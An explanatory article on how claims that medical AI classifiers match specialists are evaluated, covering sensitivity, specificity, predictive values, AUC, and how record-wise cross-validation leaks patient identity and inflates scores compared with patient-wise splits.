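# Comparing medical AI classifiers with specialists: sensitivity, specificity and patient-wise cross-validation

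## What a claim of specialist-level accuracy consists of

A medical AI classifier is a computer program that uses data about a patient, such as a photograph of the retina or a voice recording, to classify the patient as having or not having a particular condition. Developers build most of these programs by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the known answers for thousands of examples. Many published studies report that such a program diagnoses a disease as well as specialists in that disease do.

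A claim of specialist-level accuracy, or parity claim, is a claim that a particular classifier was as sensitive and as specific as particular specialists, on a particular set of patients and against a particular reference standard. The researchers chose every part of this comparison, and a different choice can turn a tie into a win or a loss for the classifier.

### Records, truth and held-back data

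A record is one item of data that the classifier is given, such as an image, a slice of a scan, a voice recording or the data from one eye. Patients often supply several. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) tested a neural network (a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers) on 9,963 photographs of the back of the eye from 4,997 people, or about two each.

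The reference standard is whatever a study treats as the truth. For skin cancer it can be a biopsy, a laboratory examination of a tissue sample. For eye photographs, Gulshan and colleagues used a vote, counting an image as diseased if at least half of a panel of seven or eight ophthalmologists judged it bad enough to refer the patient. On the larger of their two test sets, all eight doctors agreed on only 19.6% of the images classed as diseased. The team acknowledged that the network might do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss. A biopsy is more reliable, but it exists only for patients whose lesion someone thought suspicious enough to sample.

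Training data are the records from which the model learns, and test data are the records that the developers hold back to test it. Many projects also use a third set for decisions such as when to stop training. Machine-learning researchers tend to call this third set the validation set, while medical researchers use "validation" for the test itself, which causes confusion. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, avoid this confusion by counting any data that influenced a choice about the model as development data, whatever their label.

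### Two error rates and one table

Most classifiers produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. At that threshold, sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who get a positive result, and specificity is the share of people without the condition who get a negative one.

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% examines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill.

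| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 270 |
| Negative result | 10 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 people with a positive result, only 90 are ill, so a person who tests positive has a one in three chance of being ill. This figure, 33%, is the positive predictive value, and it is much lower than "90% sensitive and 80% specific" might suggest. The healthy outnumber the ill nine to one, so a 20% error rate among the healthy produces twice as many positives as a 90% detection rate among the ill. The negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who are healthy, which here is 720 out of 730, or about 99%.

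Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the condition. With it, as Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, set out, the positive predictive value follows from the two error rates:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator of the positive predictive value is the fraction of everybody tested who are ill and test positive, and the denominator adds the fraction who are healthy and test positive. In the example, this gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or 33%. If only the prevalence changed, the same classifier would have a positive predictive value of 82% when half the patients are ill and 4% when one in a hundred is.

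Researchers often include extra ill patients in a test set because otherwise they would have too few to measure sensitivity. Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, warn against calculating predictive values directly from such a set. It is better to calculate them from the study's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence where the test will be used. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the population changes. Monaghan and colleagues treat them as stable for practical purposes but acknowledge that features of the population can change them.

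Sensitivity and specificity also depend on whether they are calculated per record or per person. Ying and colleagues note that if a clinic refers anyone who tests positive in either eye, sensitivity is higher per person than per eye, and specificity is lower. A study that scores its network per eye and its doctors per patient would be comparing different quantities.

A measured sensitivity is also subject to chance. For large independent samples, the usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / n), where n is the number of ill patients. With 100 ill patients and a sensitivity of 90%, the interval runs from about 84% to 96%. Testing 900 healthy patients as well does not narrow it, so a study with thousands of images can still give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity if few of them show the disease.

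### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold makes more people test positive, so the classifier detects more of the ill but also raises more false alarms among the healthy. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Monaghan and colleagues illustrate this with PSA density, a test that doesn't use AI but follows the same arithmetic. PSA density is the blood level of a protein made by the prostate, divided by the volume of the gland. Among 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy, 499 had clinically significant cancer. The sensitivity and specificity percentages below, and the counts in the middle row, are from Monaghan and colleagues; the other values are calculated from their figures.

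| PSA density that counts as positive | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or more | 99.6% | 3% | about 2 | about 1,610 | 25% |
| 0.08 or more | 98% | 16% | 10 | 1,400 | 35% |
| 0.15 or more | 72% | 57% | about 140 | about 715 | 60% |

Accuracy, in the last column, is the share of all verdicts that are right. It rises from 25% to 60% as the number of missed cancers goes from 2 to 140. A doctor who never recommended a biopsy would miss all 499 cancers and still have an accuracy of 77%, higher than any row in the table. Similarly, the classifier in the 1,000-patient example has an accuracy of 81%, while a program that always printed "healthy" would get 90%. Accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so it depends mostly on how many verdicts are right in the larger group, usually the healthy.

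Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold must be chosen on medical grounds, according to how much each kind of error harms the patient. They object to the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because this treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% to decide on more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX flagged 414 of 434 cancers and 164 of 460 benign tumours at that threshold. But clinicians from different countries named acceptable thresholds from 5% to 40%.

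Specialists also have decision thresholds, although these can't be observed directly. A dermatologist who sends every doubtful mole for biopsy will have higher sensitivity and lower specificity than a colleague who biopsies fewer, even if both are equally good at telling malignant moles from benign ones. This makes it harder to establish that a classifier is as sensitive and as specific as specialists, because a classifier that scores higher on one measure and lower on the other may differ from them only in its threshold.

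The ROC curve shows a classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every threshold. It starts with the threshold above the highest patient's score, so that nobody tests positive. As the threshold drops past each patient's score in turn, the curve moves up if the patient is ill, because sensitivity rises, and right if the patient is healthy, because the false-positive rate rises. A good classifier's curve rises steeply before it moves far to the right.

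The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses this to one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If three ill patients have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two healthy ones have 0.6 and 0.2, the ill patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

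The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would therefore leave the AUC at 0.91, although even women at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for surgery. In their view, no AUC is high enough to establish that a model is useful. Baygin and colleagues construct an example in which prevalence changes but the AUC does not. A classifier has an AUC of 0.934 both in a group where half the people are ill and in a group where 5% are, but at the same threshold its positive predictive value is 94% in the first group and 47% in the second.

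### The studies of 2016 and 2017

The now familiar plot of a network's curve with a panel of specialists marked around it comes mostly from two papers published within two months of each other. In the first, Gulshan and colleagues, mostly at Google, studied diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They trained their network on 128,175 photographs, each graded three to seven times by doctors from a pool of 54, and set two thresholds before running it on the test sets.

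They chose the first threshold to approximate the specificity of the ophthalmologists who had graded the development images, about 98%. Matching specificity allows sensitivity to be compared without differences in caution distorting the result. On the larger test set, the network's sensitivity was 90.3% and its specificity 98.1%. It flagged 767 images, of which 617 were diseased by the panel's vote, for a positive predictive value of 80%. The second threshold, meant for screening, gave a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4%. By the same arithmetic, it catches roughly 50 more diseased images but raises some 385 more false alarms, and the predictive value drops to about 55%.

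Those figures were striking at the time. On a public set of French eye photographs, an earlier program had reached 96.8% sensitivity but only 59.4% specificity, while the new network reached 96.1% sensitivity and 93.9% specificity, although the two studies used different reference standards. Gulshan and colleagues plotted the network's ROC curve and marked each ophthalmologist as a dot on the same graph. The majority vote of these same ophthalmologists defined the correct answers, which if anything made the doctors look more accurate. Gulshan and colleagues formally concluded only that the network had high sensitivity and specificity, and left open whether using it would improve anyone's care.

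*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues at Stanford, 2017) describes a network trained on nearly 130,000 images of skin disease and tested on images with biopsy results. At least 21 dermatologists looked at the same test images and said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. When each dermatologist's sensitivity and specificity were plotted as a point, most of the points fell below the network's curve. The group described the network's performance as "on par with all tested experts".

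The tests behind that sentence were small, with 135, 130 and 111 images. One of them contained 33 melanomas, so a single missed melanoma moved a dermatologist's sensitivity by three percentage points. Nearly half the lesions in the first test and almost two-thirds in the third were malignant, so these tests can't provide predictive values for ordinary practice. The comparison also gave the network an advantage, because its curve offers a threshold to match each dermatologist's single point, while a clinic must choose one threshold in advance. Esteva and colleagues wrote that dermatologists draw on more than a lesion's appearance, and that the network still needed testing in a real clinic.

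Journals already had a checklist, STARD, for studies of diagnostic tests. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, the 30 items in its 2015 version include the definition of the threshold, whether the people reading the test were masked, and confidence intervals. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu et al., 2025) later adapted the checklist for AI by adding or modifying 18 items, including how researchers handled their data sets and evaluated the AI.

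### Patients the model has not seen

Everything so far assumes that the test is fair. A model can do well on its training records by memorising them, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will perform on new patients. When there is plenty of data, researchers set some aside and test the model on it once, which they call a hold-out. Medical data sets are often too small for that. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a data set with 120 observations, 20 of them positive. Holding back 15% leaves about three positive cases in the test set, so one extra miss lowers sensitivity by 33 percentage points.

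Cross-validation gets more out of the same data by giving every record a turn in the test set. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, date the idea to the 1930s and its most common form, k-fold cross-validation, to the 1960s. The k stands for the number of parts, usually five or ten. With five it goes like this:

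1. Divide the data into five parts of equal size, the folds.
2. Put the first fold aside and train a model on the other four.
3. Run that model on the first fold and keep its scores.
4. Start again with a fresh model, this time putting the second fold aside, and carry on until each fold has been the test set once.
5. Combine the results, either by pooling all the held-back predictions in one table or by working out sensitivity and specificity for each fold and averaging.

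Five-fold cross-validation produces five models, and a hospital may not receive any of them. Developers normally train a final model on all the data and report the cross-validated figures as an estimate of how it will perform. The estimate is valid only if developers repeat every step that learns from data in each round, using only the training folds. These steps include rescaling the measurements, choosing which ones to use, and setting the threshold.

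Step 1 does not specify how to divide the data when patients contribute more than one record. Suppose 100 patients have ten images each, and the 1,000 images are divided into five folds of 200. Record-wise cross-validation assigns the images to folds at random. For any image in the test fold, on average about seven of the same patient's nine other images will then be in the training data, and the chance that none of them is there is less than one in a million. Practically every test image therefore comes from a patient whose other images and diagnosis were used in training, so the model can score well by recognising the patient.

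The alternative is to shuffle the patients rather than the images. Each fold gets 20 people with all ten of their images, and the model trains on 80 people and is tested on the other 20. This is called patient-wise, subject-wise or grouped cross-validation. If 20 of the 100 patients are ill, a careful researcher will also put four of them in each fold, so that no fold has too few ill patients. Both procedures have five folds and test each of the 1,000 images once, so a paper that mentions only "five-fold cross-validation" could mean either. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that the split should match the intended use, so a model meant to diagnose new patients needs a patient-wise split.

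Keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of the split can take work when the images come from public collections that don't name patients. Esteva and colleagues, who used nine-fold cross-validation early in their study, had many pictures of the same lesion from different angles and of similar lesions on the same person. They linked these pictures using camera data stored in the files, information from the source collections and an automated search for near-matches, then kept each linked cluster on one side of the split. Gulshan and colleagues had patient codes for 89.3% of their development images, so more than 13,000 images could not be grouped by code.

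## Why records from one patient must stay together: the statistical argument

A test on held-back data is meant to show how a program will perform in a clinic, so the program must not have information that it would lack there. Saeb and colleagues used this reasoning in 2017 to argue for patient-wise splits, because a program that diagnoses new patients will have no earlier recordings of them labelled with the correct diagnosis. For the same reason, a test of whether a program will work in another clinic should keep all records from the test clinics out of the training data. Record-wise cross-validation can train a program on nine recordings of a patient, labelled with the diagnosis, and then test it on a tenth. This matches no realistic diagnostic situation, because the clinic would already know the patient's diagnosis.

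### Four people and their walking speeds

Saeb and colleagues illustrate the danger with four imaginary people and a program that uses walking speed to detect Parkinson's disease, a brain disorder that slows movement. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. The other two have Parkinson's and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person always walks at the same speed and supplies ten records.

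In a record-wise test, suppose the program is tested on one record from the healthy person who walks at 0.4. The training data contain nine more records at exactly 0.4, all labelled healthy, and nobody with Parkinson's walks at that speed, so the program only has to look up the speed. The same is true for the other three people, so it scores 100%.

In a patient-wise test, the program must classify each person using data from the other three. Saeb and colleagues put its accuracy at roughly 50%, the same as a simple rule that classifies everyone below a single cut-off speed as ill.

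| Person held out | Best cut-off from the other three | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, 1.0 m/s | between 0.2 and 0.4 | healthy (right) |
| Healthy, 0.4 m/s | between 0.6 and 1.0 | Parkinson's (wrong) |
| Parkinson's, 0.6 m/s | between 0.2 and 0.4 | healthy (wrong) |
| Parkinson's, 0.2 m/s | between 0.6 and 1.0 | Parkinson's (right) |

The 50% depends on the kind of rule the program uses. A program that copied the diagnosis of the person with the most similar walking speed would get all four people wrong in the patient-wise test, because each person's nearest neighbour has the opposite diagnosis. It would still score 100% in the record-wise test. A program can therefore get a perfect record-wise score and be useless for new patients.

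Any trait that differs between people but stays constant within each person could take the place of walking speed. Saeb and colleagues mention waist size and blood type. Real measurements vary from one recording to the next, but often so little that the person can still be identified. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, studied EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Among 15 people recorded four times over 199 days, differences between people accounted for 70% of the variance in the measurements, and differences between sessions for 2.4%. In a second data set, with 103 people, differences between people accounted for 81%.

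The group then trained a classifier on recordings from 63 people, 33 of them with major depression, only to recognise each person. Looking up the diagnosis of each person it recognised separated the depressed from the healthy perfectly, with an AUC of 1. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* similarly reports that classifiers trained on record-wise splits to name the child instead of the diagnosis were right every time.

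### A simulation of the bias

To find out when record-wise testing misleads, Saeb and colleagues simulated patients for whom they could calculate the true error. Their formula for the value of feature n (one measured quantity) in record r of person s is:

value = a × β(s) + b × u(s, n) + c × v(s, r, n) + d × ε(n)

The first term represents the disease. β is 1 for an ill person and −1 for a healthy one, so illness shifts every feature by 2a. The second term makes each person distinctive, because the simulation draws the random number u once per person and feature and reuses it in all of that person's records. In the third term, v is a new random number for every record and represents variation within a person. The last term shifts a feature equally for everybody, so it does not affect diagnosis.

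Each simulated person had 100 records of ten features. Saeb and colleagues fixed a at 0.5 and d at 0.1, varied b and c from 0 to 2, and varied the number of people from 4 to 32, half of them ill. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, on half the records or half the people and tested it on the rest. They also simulated ten more people, used in neither step, and took the classifier's error on them as the true error.

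The patient-wise estimate came close to the true error, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. With few people, raising b sharply increased the patient-wise error but left the record-wise error roughly unchanged. The reason is clearest when b is 2 and c is 0, which makes all of a person's records identical. A classifier can then score 100% on a record-wise test by looking up the matching record. For a new person, even the best possible rule, which adds up the ten features, would be right only about 79% of the time. The sums for ill and healthy people differ by 10 on average, but the standard deviation within each group is about 6.3, so the groups overlap.

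The bias shrank as the number of people grew, but it had not disappeared at 32. A classifier can tell four people apart with crude boundaries. With 32 people and some variation between records, the records most similar to a test record more often belong to other people, who may have either diagnosis. Recognition then becomes unreliable, which lowers the inflated performance estimate. More people also provide more examples of the disease, which raises the classifier's performance on new patients toward that estimate.

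The bias can be slight in other kinds of data. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, simulated data in clusters, such as members of a household, where the outcome varied within a cluster. Random splitting slightly underestimated the error with 10 clusters and made no notable difference with 50. The bias was considerably larger when one feature was constant within each cluster. Diagnosis from repeated recordings is more prone to bias, because all of a patient's records carry the same diagnosis and many bodily traits barely change between them.

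### The effect on a comparison with specialists

Leakage is particularly harmful when a program is compared with human specialists. Suppose a program correctly classifies 98% of records from patients in its training data and 78% of records from other patients, while specialists who judge the same test records are right on 85%. For new patients, the program is seven percentage points worse than the specialists.

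If f is the share of test records that come from patients in the training data, the program's measured accuracy is:

0.98 × f + 0.78 × (1 − f) = 0.78 + 0.20 × f

If half the test records come from patients who also have records in the training set, the program scores 88% and appears to beat the specialists by three points. If the share is 35%, both score 85%. In record-wise cross-validation with ten images per patient, nearly all test records come from these patients, so the program would score about 98% and appear to beat the specialists by 13 points.

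The specialists' score stays at 85% throughout because they haven't seen these patients' other records with the diagnosis attached. When researchers compare two programs on the same leaky split, both scores rise, and the better program may still come out ahead. In a comparison with doctors, only the program's score rises, so the difference grows by the full amount of the inflation. A larger test set doesn't fix this. If half the records still came from patients in the training data, the confidence interval would narrow around 88%, and the program's false advantage would become statistically significant.

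### Little's objections

Two reviewers of the 2017 paper thought its advice too simple. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains their objections and a reply from Saeb and colleagues. Max Little, a mathematician who had worked on detecting Parkinson's disease from the voice, accepted that classifiers can learn to recognise people but denied that patient-wise testing was the solution.

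Little's main argument is mathematical. The standard theory of cross-validation assumes that records are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is a separate draw from the same source. He described a model that meets this assumption even though records cluster by patient. It generates each record by picking a patient at random from a pool and then drawing a value from that patient's own distribution. A random split of these records is valid, but a split by patient puts different distributions into the training and test sets, which violates the assumption.

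He supported the model with voice recordings that people with Parkinson's had made at home, about 140 per person according to *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026). For the voice feature he plotted, every person's values differed significantly from everyone else's, but successive recordings by the same person were almost uncorrelated (0.06 on average). He concluded that the records showed no dependence that would call for a patient-wise split, and that using one would produce a severe mismatch.

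Little also thought that patient-wise testing could make a good classifier look bad. Holding out one person may remove a critical part of the pattern from the training data. If the slow healthy walker is held out, for example, the training data no longer include a healthy person who walks at 0.4 metres per second. The classifier then underfits, meaning it captures too little of the real relationship. He saw this as an alternative explanation for the gap Saeb and colleagues had found between the two methods. In small studies with very different patients, results would also vary widely with who was in the test set.

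His last objection was about confounds, which are traits that correlate with the diagnosis in a data set. If all the healthy participants are younger than the ill ones, a classifier can learn to detect age. It will then pass a patient-wise test, and readers may trust the result more because the researchers followed the rule. He recommended running both kinds of split, treating a discrepancy between the results as a warning, and then removing the confound.

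### New patients or known ones

The second reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux of the French research institute Inria, offered a formal way to choose between the splits. Varoquaux writes the diagnosis as y = f(X, Z) + e, where X is the measurements, e is noise, and Z is anything else that affects the data, here the identity of the patient. Cross-validation estimates a method's average error over the training sets it might be given and the future records it might be used on. The choice of split depends on how Z enters that average.

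In diagnosis, future records will come from new patients, so the average must also run over patients (it is marginal with respect to Z), and all of a patient's data must go on one side of the split. When the task is prognosis from a patient's own history, the patient is already known, so the average is conditional on Z and the patient's records belong on both sides.

This also shows the weakness in Little's main argument. His model assumes a fixed pool of patients, so future records come from the same people as the training records. A new patient's records follow a distribution that was not in the pool. The mismatch he objected to will therefore also occur in the clinic, and a test that avoids it measures performance on an easier task. The simulation by Saeb and colleagues has the structure he described, with each person's records drawn independently, yet the record-wise estimate of performance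 on new people is still far too high. The low correlation between successive recordings shows only that they don't drift together around the person's average. A classifier can still identify people by the differences between their averages, and Little's own plot showed such differences for every person.

Statisticians have since worked out a precise condition. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, gave a criterion for when ordinary cross-validation is suitable for correlated data. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extended it to any measure of error. Ordinary cross-validation is unbiased if a test record is related to the training data in the same way as a future record will be. For squared error, they derive the size of the bias:

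true error − estimated error = 2 × (C_test − C_use)

Here C_test is the covariance between prediction and truth (how closely the two vary together) during cross-validation, and C_use is their covariance when the model is in use. If a random split lets the model recognise test patients, its predictions follow the truth more closely in the test than they will in the clinic, so C_test is larger than C_use and the true error is larger than the estimate. Yuval and Rosset stress that correlation among the training records is no reason in itself to reject a random split. Little's argument is correct on that point, but in diagnosis the relation between test and training records changes between a random split and clinical use, so his conclusion doesn't follow.

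In their reply, Saeb and colleagues called it obvious that patient-wise testing imitates diagnosis. They wrote that record-wise testing on a small data set could make it seem possible to diagnose Parkinson's from the length of people's noses, and they expected start-ups based on such results to fail. They added that patient-wise testing requires the study's patients to be a random sample of the people whom the program will later diagnose.

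### What remains of the other objections

Underfitting occurs, but it can't account for the whole gap. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) devised a way to measure separately how much a classifier relies on recognising patients. They shuffled the diagnoses among the patients, giving all of a patient's records the same new label, then trained and tested record-wise. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with disease, so a classifier that scores well on them must be recognising people.

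With voice recordings from 22 smartphone users, half of them with Parkinson's, the shuffled diagnoses gave AUCs centred on 0.95. The AUC with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of these, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about the disease. In a finger-tapping task, the AUC with the real diagnoses was higher than nearly all those with shuffled ones, which suggests the classifier had also learned something about the disease.

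Chaibub Neto and colleagues also found evidence of underfitting in their patient-wise tests, though not enough to explain the whole difference between the methods. They expect less underfitting with more patients, since a larger training set is less likely to miss an important part of the pattern. People were harder to recognise in the larger groups, as in the simulation, but those groups also included people with fewer recordings, who would have been harder to recognise anyway. Underfitting in the test isn't necessarily a fault of the test, because a program trained on a few very different patients will also do badly with the next patient.

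Little's worry about a mismatch holds in a narrower form when researchers leave out one patient at a time. Suppose 10 of 20 patients are ill. If an ill patient is left out, 9 of the remaining 19 are ill (47%). If a healthy patient is left out, 10 of the remaining 19 are ill (53%). A model that has learned nothing and predicts the proportion of ill patients in its training data will therefore score every ill patient lower than every healthy one, so its AUC is 0.

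*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) reports that logistic regression, a common type of model, had a mean AUC of 0.23 on random data when tested by leaving out one case at a time. A fair test would give 0.5. The paper corrects this by also dropping one randomly chosen case with the opposite label from the training data each time. In four re-analyses of published models, the correction raised the AUC by 0.005 to 0.021, so leave-one-out usually underestimates performance only slightly when a model has a real signal to work with. Varoquaux also advised against leaving out one case at a time, and recommended repeated splits with test sets of 10% to 20% of the data.

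The wide variation in patient-wise results is mostly an honest reflection of how few patients there are. Baygin and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of independent records to which a clustered data set is equivalent:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The effective sample size is N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of records, m the number per patient, and ρ the correlation between records of the same patient. For 600 EEG segments from 30 people, with a correlation of 0.6, it is about 48. A record-wise test hides this shortage of independent data. In the depression data of Ugail and colleagues, the AUC varied across ten repeated splits with a standard deviation of only 0.0004 when they split by segment, which leaks data from the same person into both the training and test sets, and 0.045 when they split by person. Repeating the splits can average out chance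 variation from any one split, but it doesn't add patients.

The objection about age remains fully valid. Varoquaux agreed that a different split can measure the effect of a confound but can't remove it. He described a study that predicted people's age from brain scans. Older people tend to move more in the scanner, and the movement alters the images, so the team also tested on a subset of people in whom age and movement were uncorrelated. Chaibub Neto and colleagues addressed confounding in their choice of participants, comparing only men and matching those with and without Parkinson's on age and then education. Researchers can do this only for the confounds they have thought of and recorded.

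### When a patient should be on both sides

Some programs are meant for patients whose earlier records are available, such as one that warns a person with depression of a bad week ahead. The training data for these programs should include the patient's past. Even then a random split is wrong, as Saeb and colleagues point out, because it lets the program use later records to predict earlier ones. The program has to be trained on the earlier records and tested on the later ones. According to Baygin and colleagues, training on one of a patient's eyes and testing on the other can also be right if the program is meant to assess the second eye after a doctor has diagnosed the first.

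Because many conditions change slowly, a program tested on patients whose earlier records it was trained on can also score well by predicting that each patient will be the same as usual. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, report that guessing each person's own average explains over 80% of the variance in some measures of mood. To test whether a program improves on that guess, they propose subtracting the program's error from the guess's error, and call the difference "user lift".

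This baseline can be hard to beat. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* reports that, in seven health data sets collected by phone, the best simple guess was the user's last answer in four cases and the user's average in the other three. These guesses sometimes matched or beat untuned machine-learning models. To claim that a classifier matches specialists on known patients, a study would also have to give the specialists the same history, since a doctor who sees only today's recording lacks the information that makes the patient's usual state easy to guess.

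### The full procedure

Keeping patients together is not enough if the developers use the test patients to make decisions. Saeb and colleagues, in their reply to Little, called this indirect reuse of test data the most important weakness of patient-wise testing. For instance, developers may try 20 versions of a program and report the cross-validated score of the best one, which will be partly due to luck. Baygin and colleagues demonstrate a related error with 60 constructed cases whose diagnoses are random. Choosing the most promising features on all 60 cases before cross-validation gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while choosing them afresh within each training set gives 51.7%, which is about chance.

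Nested cross-validation prevents this by using an inner cross-validation to choose a version of the program and an outer one to estimate how well a program chosen that way will perform. Both have to split by patient. If the inner split were record-wise, it would favour the versions that are best at recognising individual patients. The outer score would still be a fair estimate, but of a badly chosen program's performance. *Evaluating Validation Strategies in Motor Imagery EEG* used such a design to classify imagined movements, holding out one person at a time and choosing among three configurations by five-fold grouped cross-validation on the others' data.

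Nested cross-validation takes more computing time. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings, the developers have to train 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 models. They can skip the inner loop if they fixed every choice before seeing the data, or skip the nesting if they have enough patients not used in training or tuning for a single final test. The full procedure for a program that will diagnose new patients is as follows.

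1. Write down the intended use, the candidate settings, the measure for choosing among them and the rule for setting the threshold.
2. Give every record a patient code. Both eyes, repeat visits and any altered copies of an image get the code of the patient they came from.
3. If there are enough patients, lock some of them away for a final test.
4. Divide the remaining patients into five outer folds, with similar numbers of ill and healthy patients in each. Put one fold aside.
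5. Divide the patients in the other four outer folds into five inner folds, again keeping each patient's records together.
6. For each candidate setting, train on four inner folds and score the fifth, until every inner fold has had its turn. Each time, learn the rescaling, the filling-in of missing values and the selection of features from the four training folds only.
7. Choose the setting with the best inner results. Set the threshold from the same inner scores, for example to match a specificity that the developers fixed in advance.
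8. Retrain with that setting on all the patients in the four outer folds, repeating every preparatory step. Apply the model and its threshold, unchanged, to the outer fold that was put aside, and save the verdicts.
9. Repeat steps 5 to 8 for each of the other outer folds. Calculate sensitivity and specificity from the saved verdicts, and base the confidence intervals on the number of patients instead of the number of records.
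10. Run the selection once more on all the patients outside the locked set, train the final model, and freeze it together with its threshold. Then open the locked set and test once. If the result leads to any change in the program, the next test needs new patients.

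## Experiments that split the same data in two ways

Researchers can measure how much a leaky split inflates a score by testing the same kind of model twice on the same real patient records, split once by record and once by patient. If nothing else changes, the gap between the two scores is the effect of the split. A 2026 audit of Parkinson's disease data shows that it is hard to keep everything else fixed.

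In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Namrata Datta and Victor Miranda Soberanis re-analysed a public collection of 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's. Each person supplied six or seven recordings. The main result is that the AUC fell from 0.892 to 0.780 when they kept each person's recordings together, but the two runs also differed in other ways. The first score is an average over 20 random splits, each with 70% of the recordings in the training set. The second comes from five-fold cross-validation, and only that run used class weighting, which makes mistakes on the smaller group (here the eight healthy people) count for more during training.

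The paper also contains a cleaner comparison, in which only the grouping differs between runs. Both use class weighting and five folds, repeated ten times. The AUC was 0.892 when recordings were split at random and 0.693 when each person's recordings were kept in the same fold. The difference is 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.33), so the headline figures understate the effect of the split by almost half.

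These figures pool the predictions from all folds. Averaging the AUC across folds instead gives 0.899 and 0.723, and the interval for that difference just includes zero, because the AUC is very unstable in a test fold with one or two healthy people. The main figure of 0.780 is also weak because it depends on a single division of the 32 people into folds. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that a widely used grouping function in scikit-learn, a software library, assigns people to folds by a fixed rule, so ten "repeats" with reshuffled rows produced the same folds each time.

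An AUC of 0.69 is still better than chance, so these voices carry some information about the disease. The result was worse on the audit's second data set, which has 5,875 recordings that 42 people with Parkinson's made at home, about 140 each. Little based his case against patient-wise testing on these recordings. The task is to predict how severe a person's symptoms are, and the measure is R², the share of the variation in severity that the predictions account for. Predicting the average severity for everybody gives an R² of about 0, and a model that does worse than that gets a negative value.

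R² was 0.105 when the recordings were split at random and −0.037 when each person's recordings were kept together. For new patients, the model's predictions were off by 9.1 points on the severity scale, compared with 8.9 for predicting the average. The model relied mostly on age, which differs between people but hardly changes within a person, like the walking speeds in the four-person example. A random forest, which can fit more complicated patterns, did even worse on new people, with an R² of −0.483, so the poor result can't be explained by the model being too simple.

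### The range of results

In the best-known demonstration, *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021), Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues cut three-dimensional brain scans into flat slices and trained three neural networks to classify the slices. With 100 Alzheimer's patients and 100 healthy people, accuracy was 66% to 69% when they split the data by person and 94% to 99% when they split it by slice. An earlier study had reported 96.25% accuracy on the same collection with a similar network, and its published code confirmed that it had split by slice. Yagis and colleagues got about 97% when they split by slice and 66% when they split by person.

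Microscope slides raise the same problem, because they are too large for a network to process whole and researchers cut them into small squares called tiles. *AI slipping on tiles* (Bussola, Maggio and colleagues, 2019) compared the two splits on four tasks. The gap ranged from almost nothing for identifying the organ a tile came from to about 30 percentage points for identifying which of eight types of breast tumour it showed. The abstract reports inflation of up to 41%, which matches the relative fall in another measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), from 0.945 to 0.561 on the tumour types.

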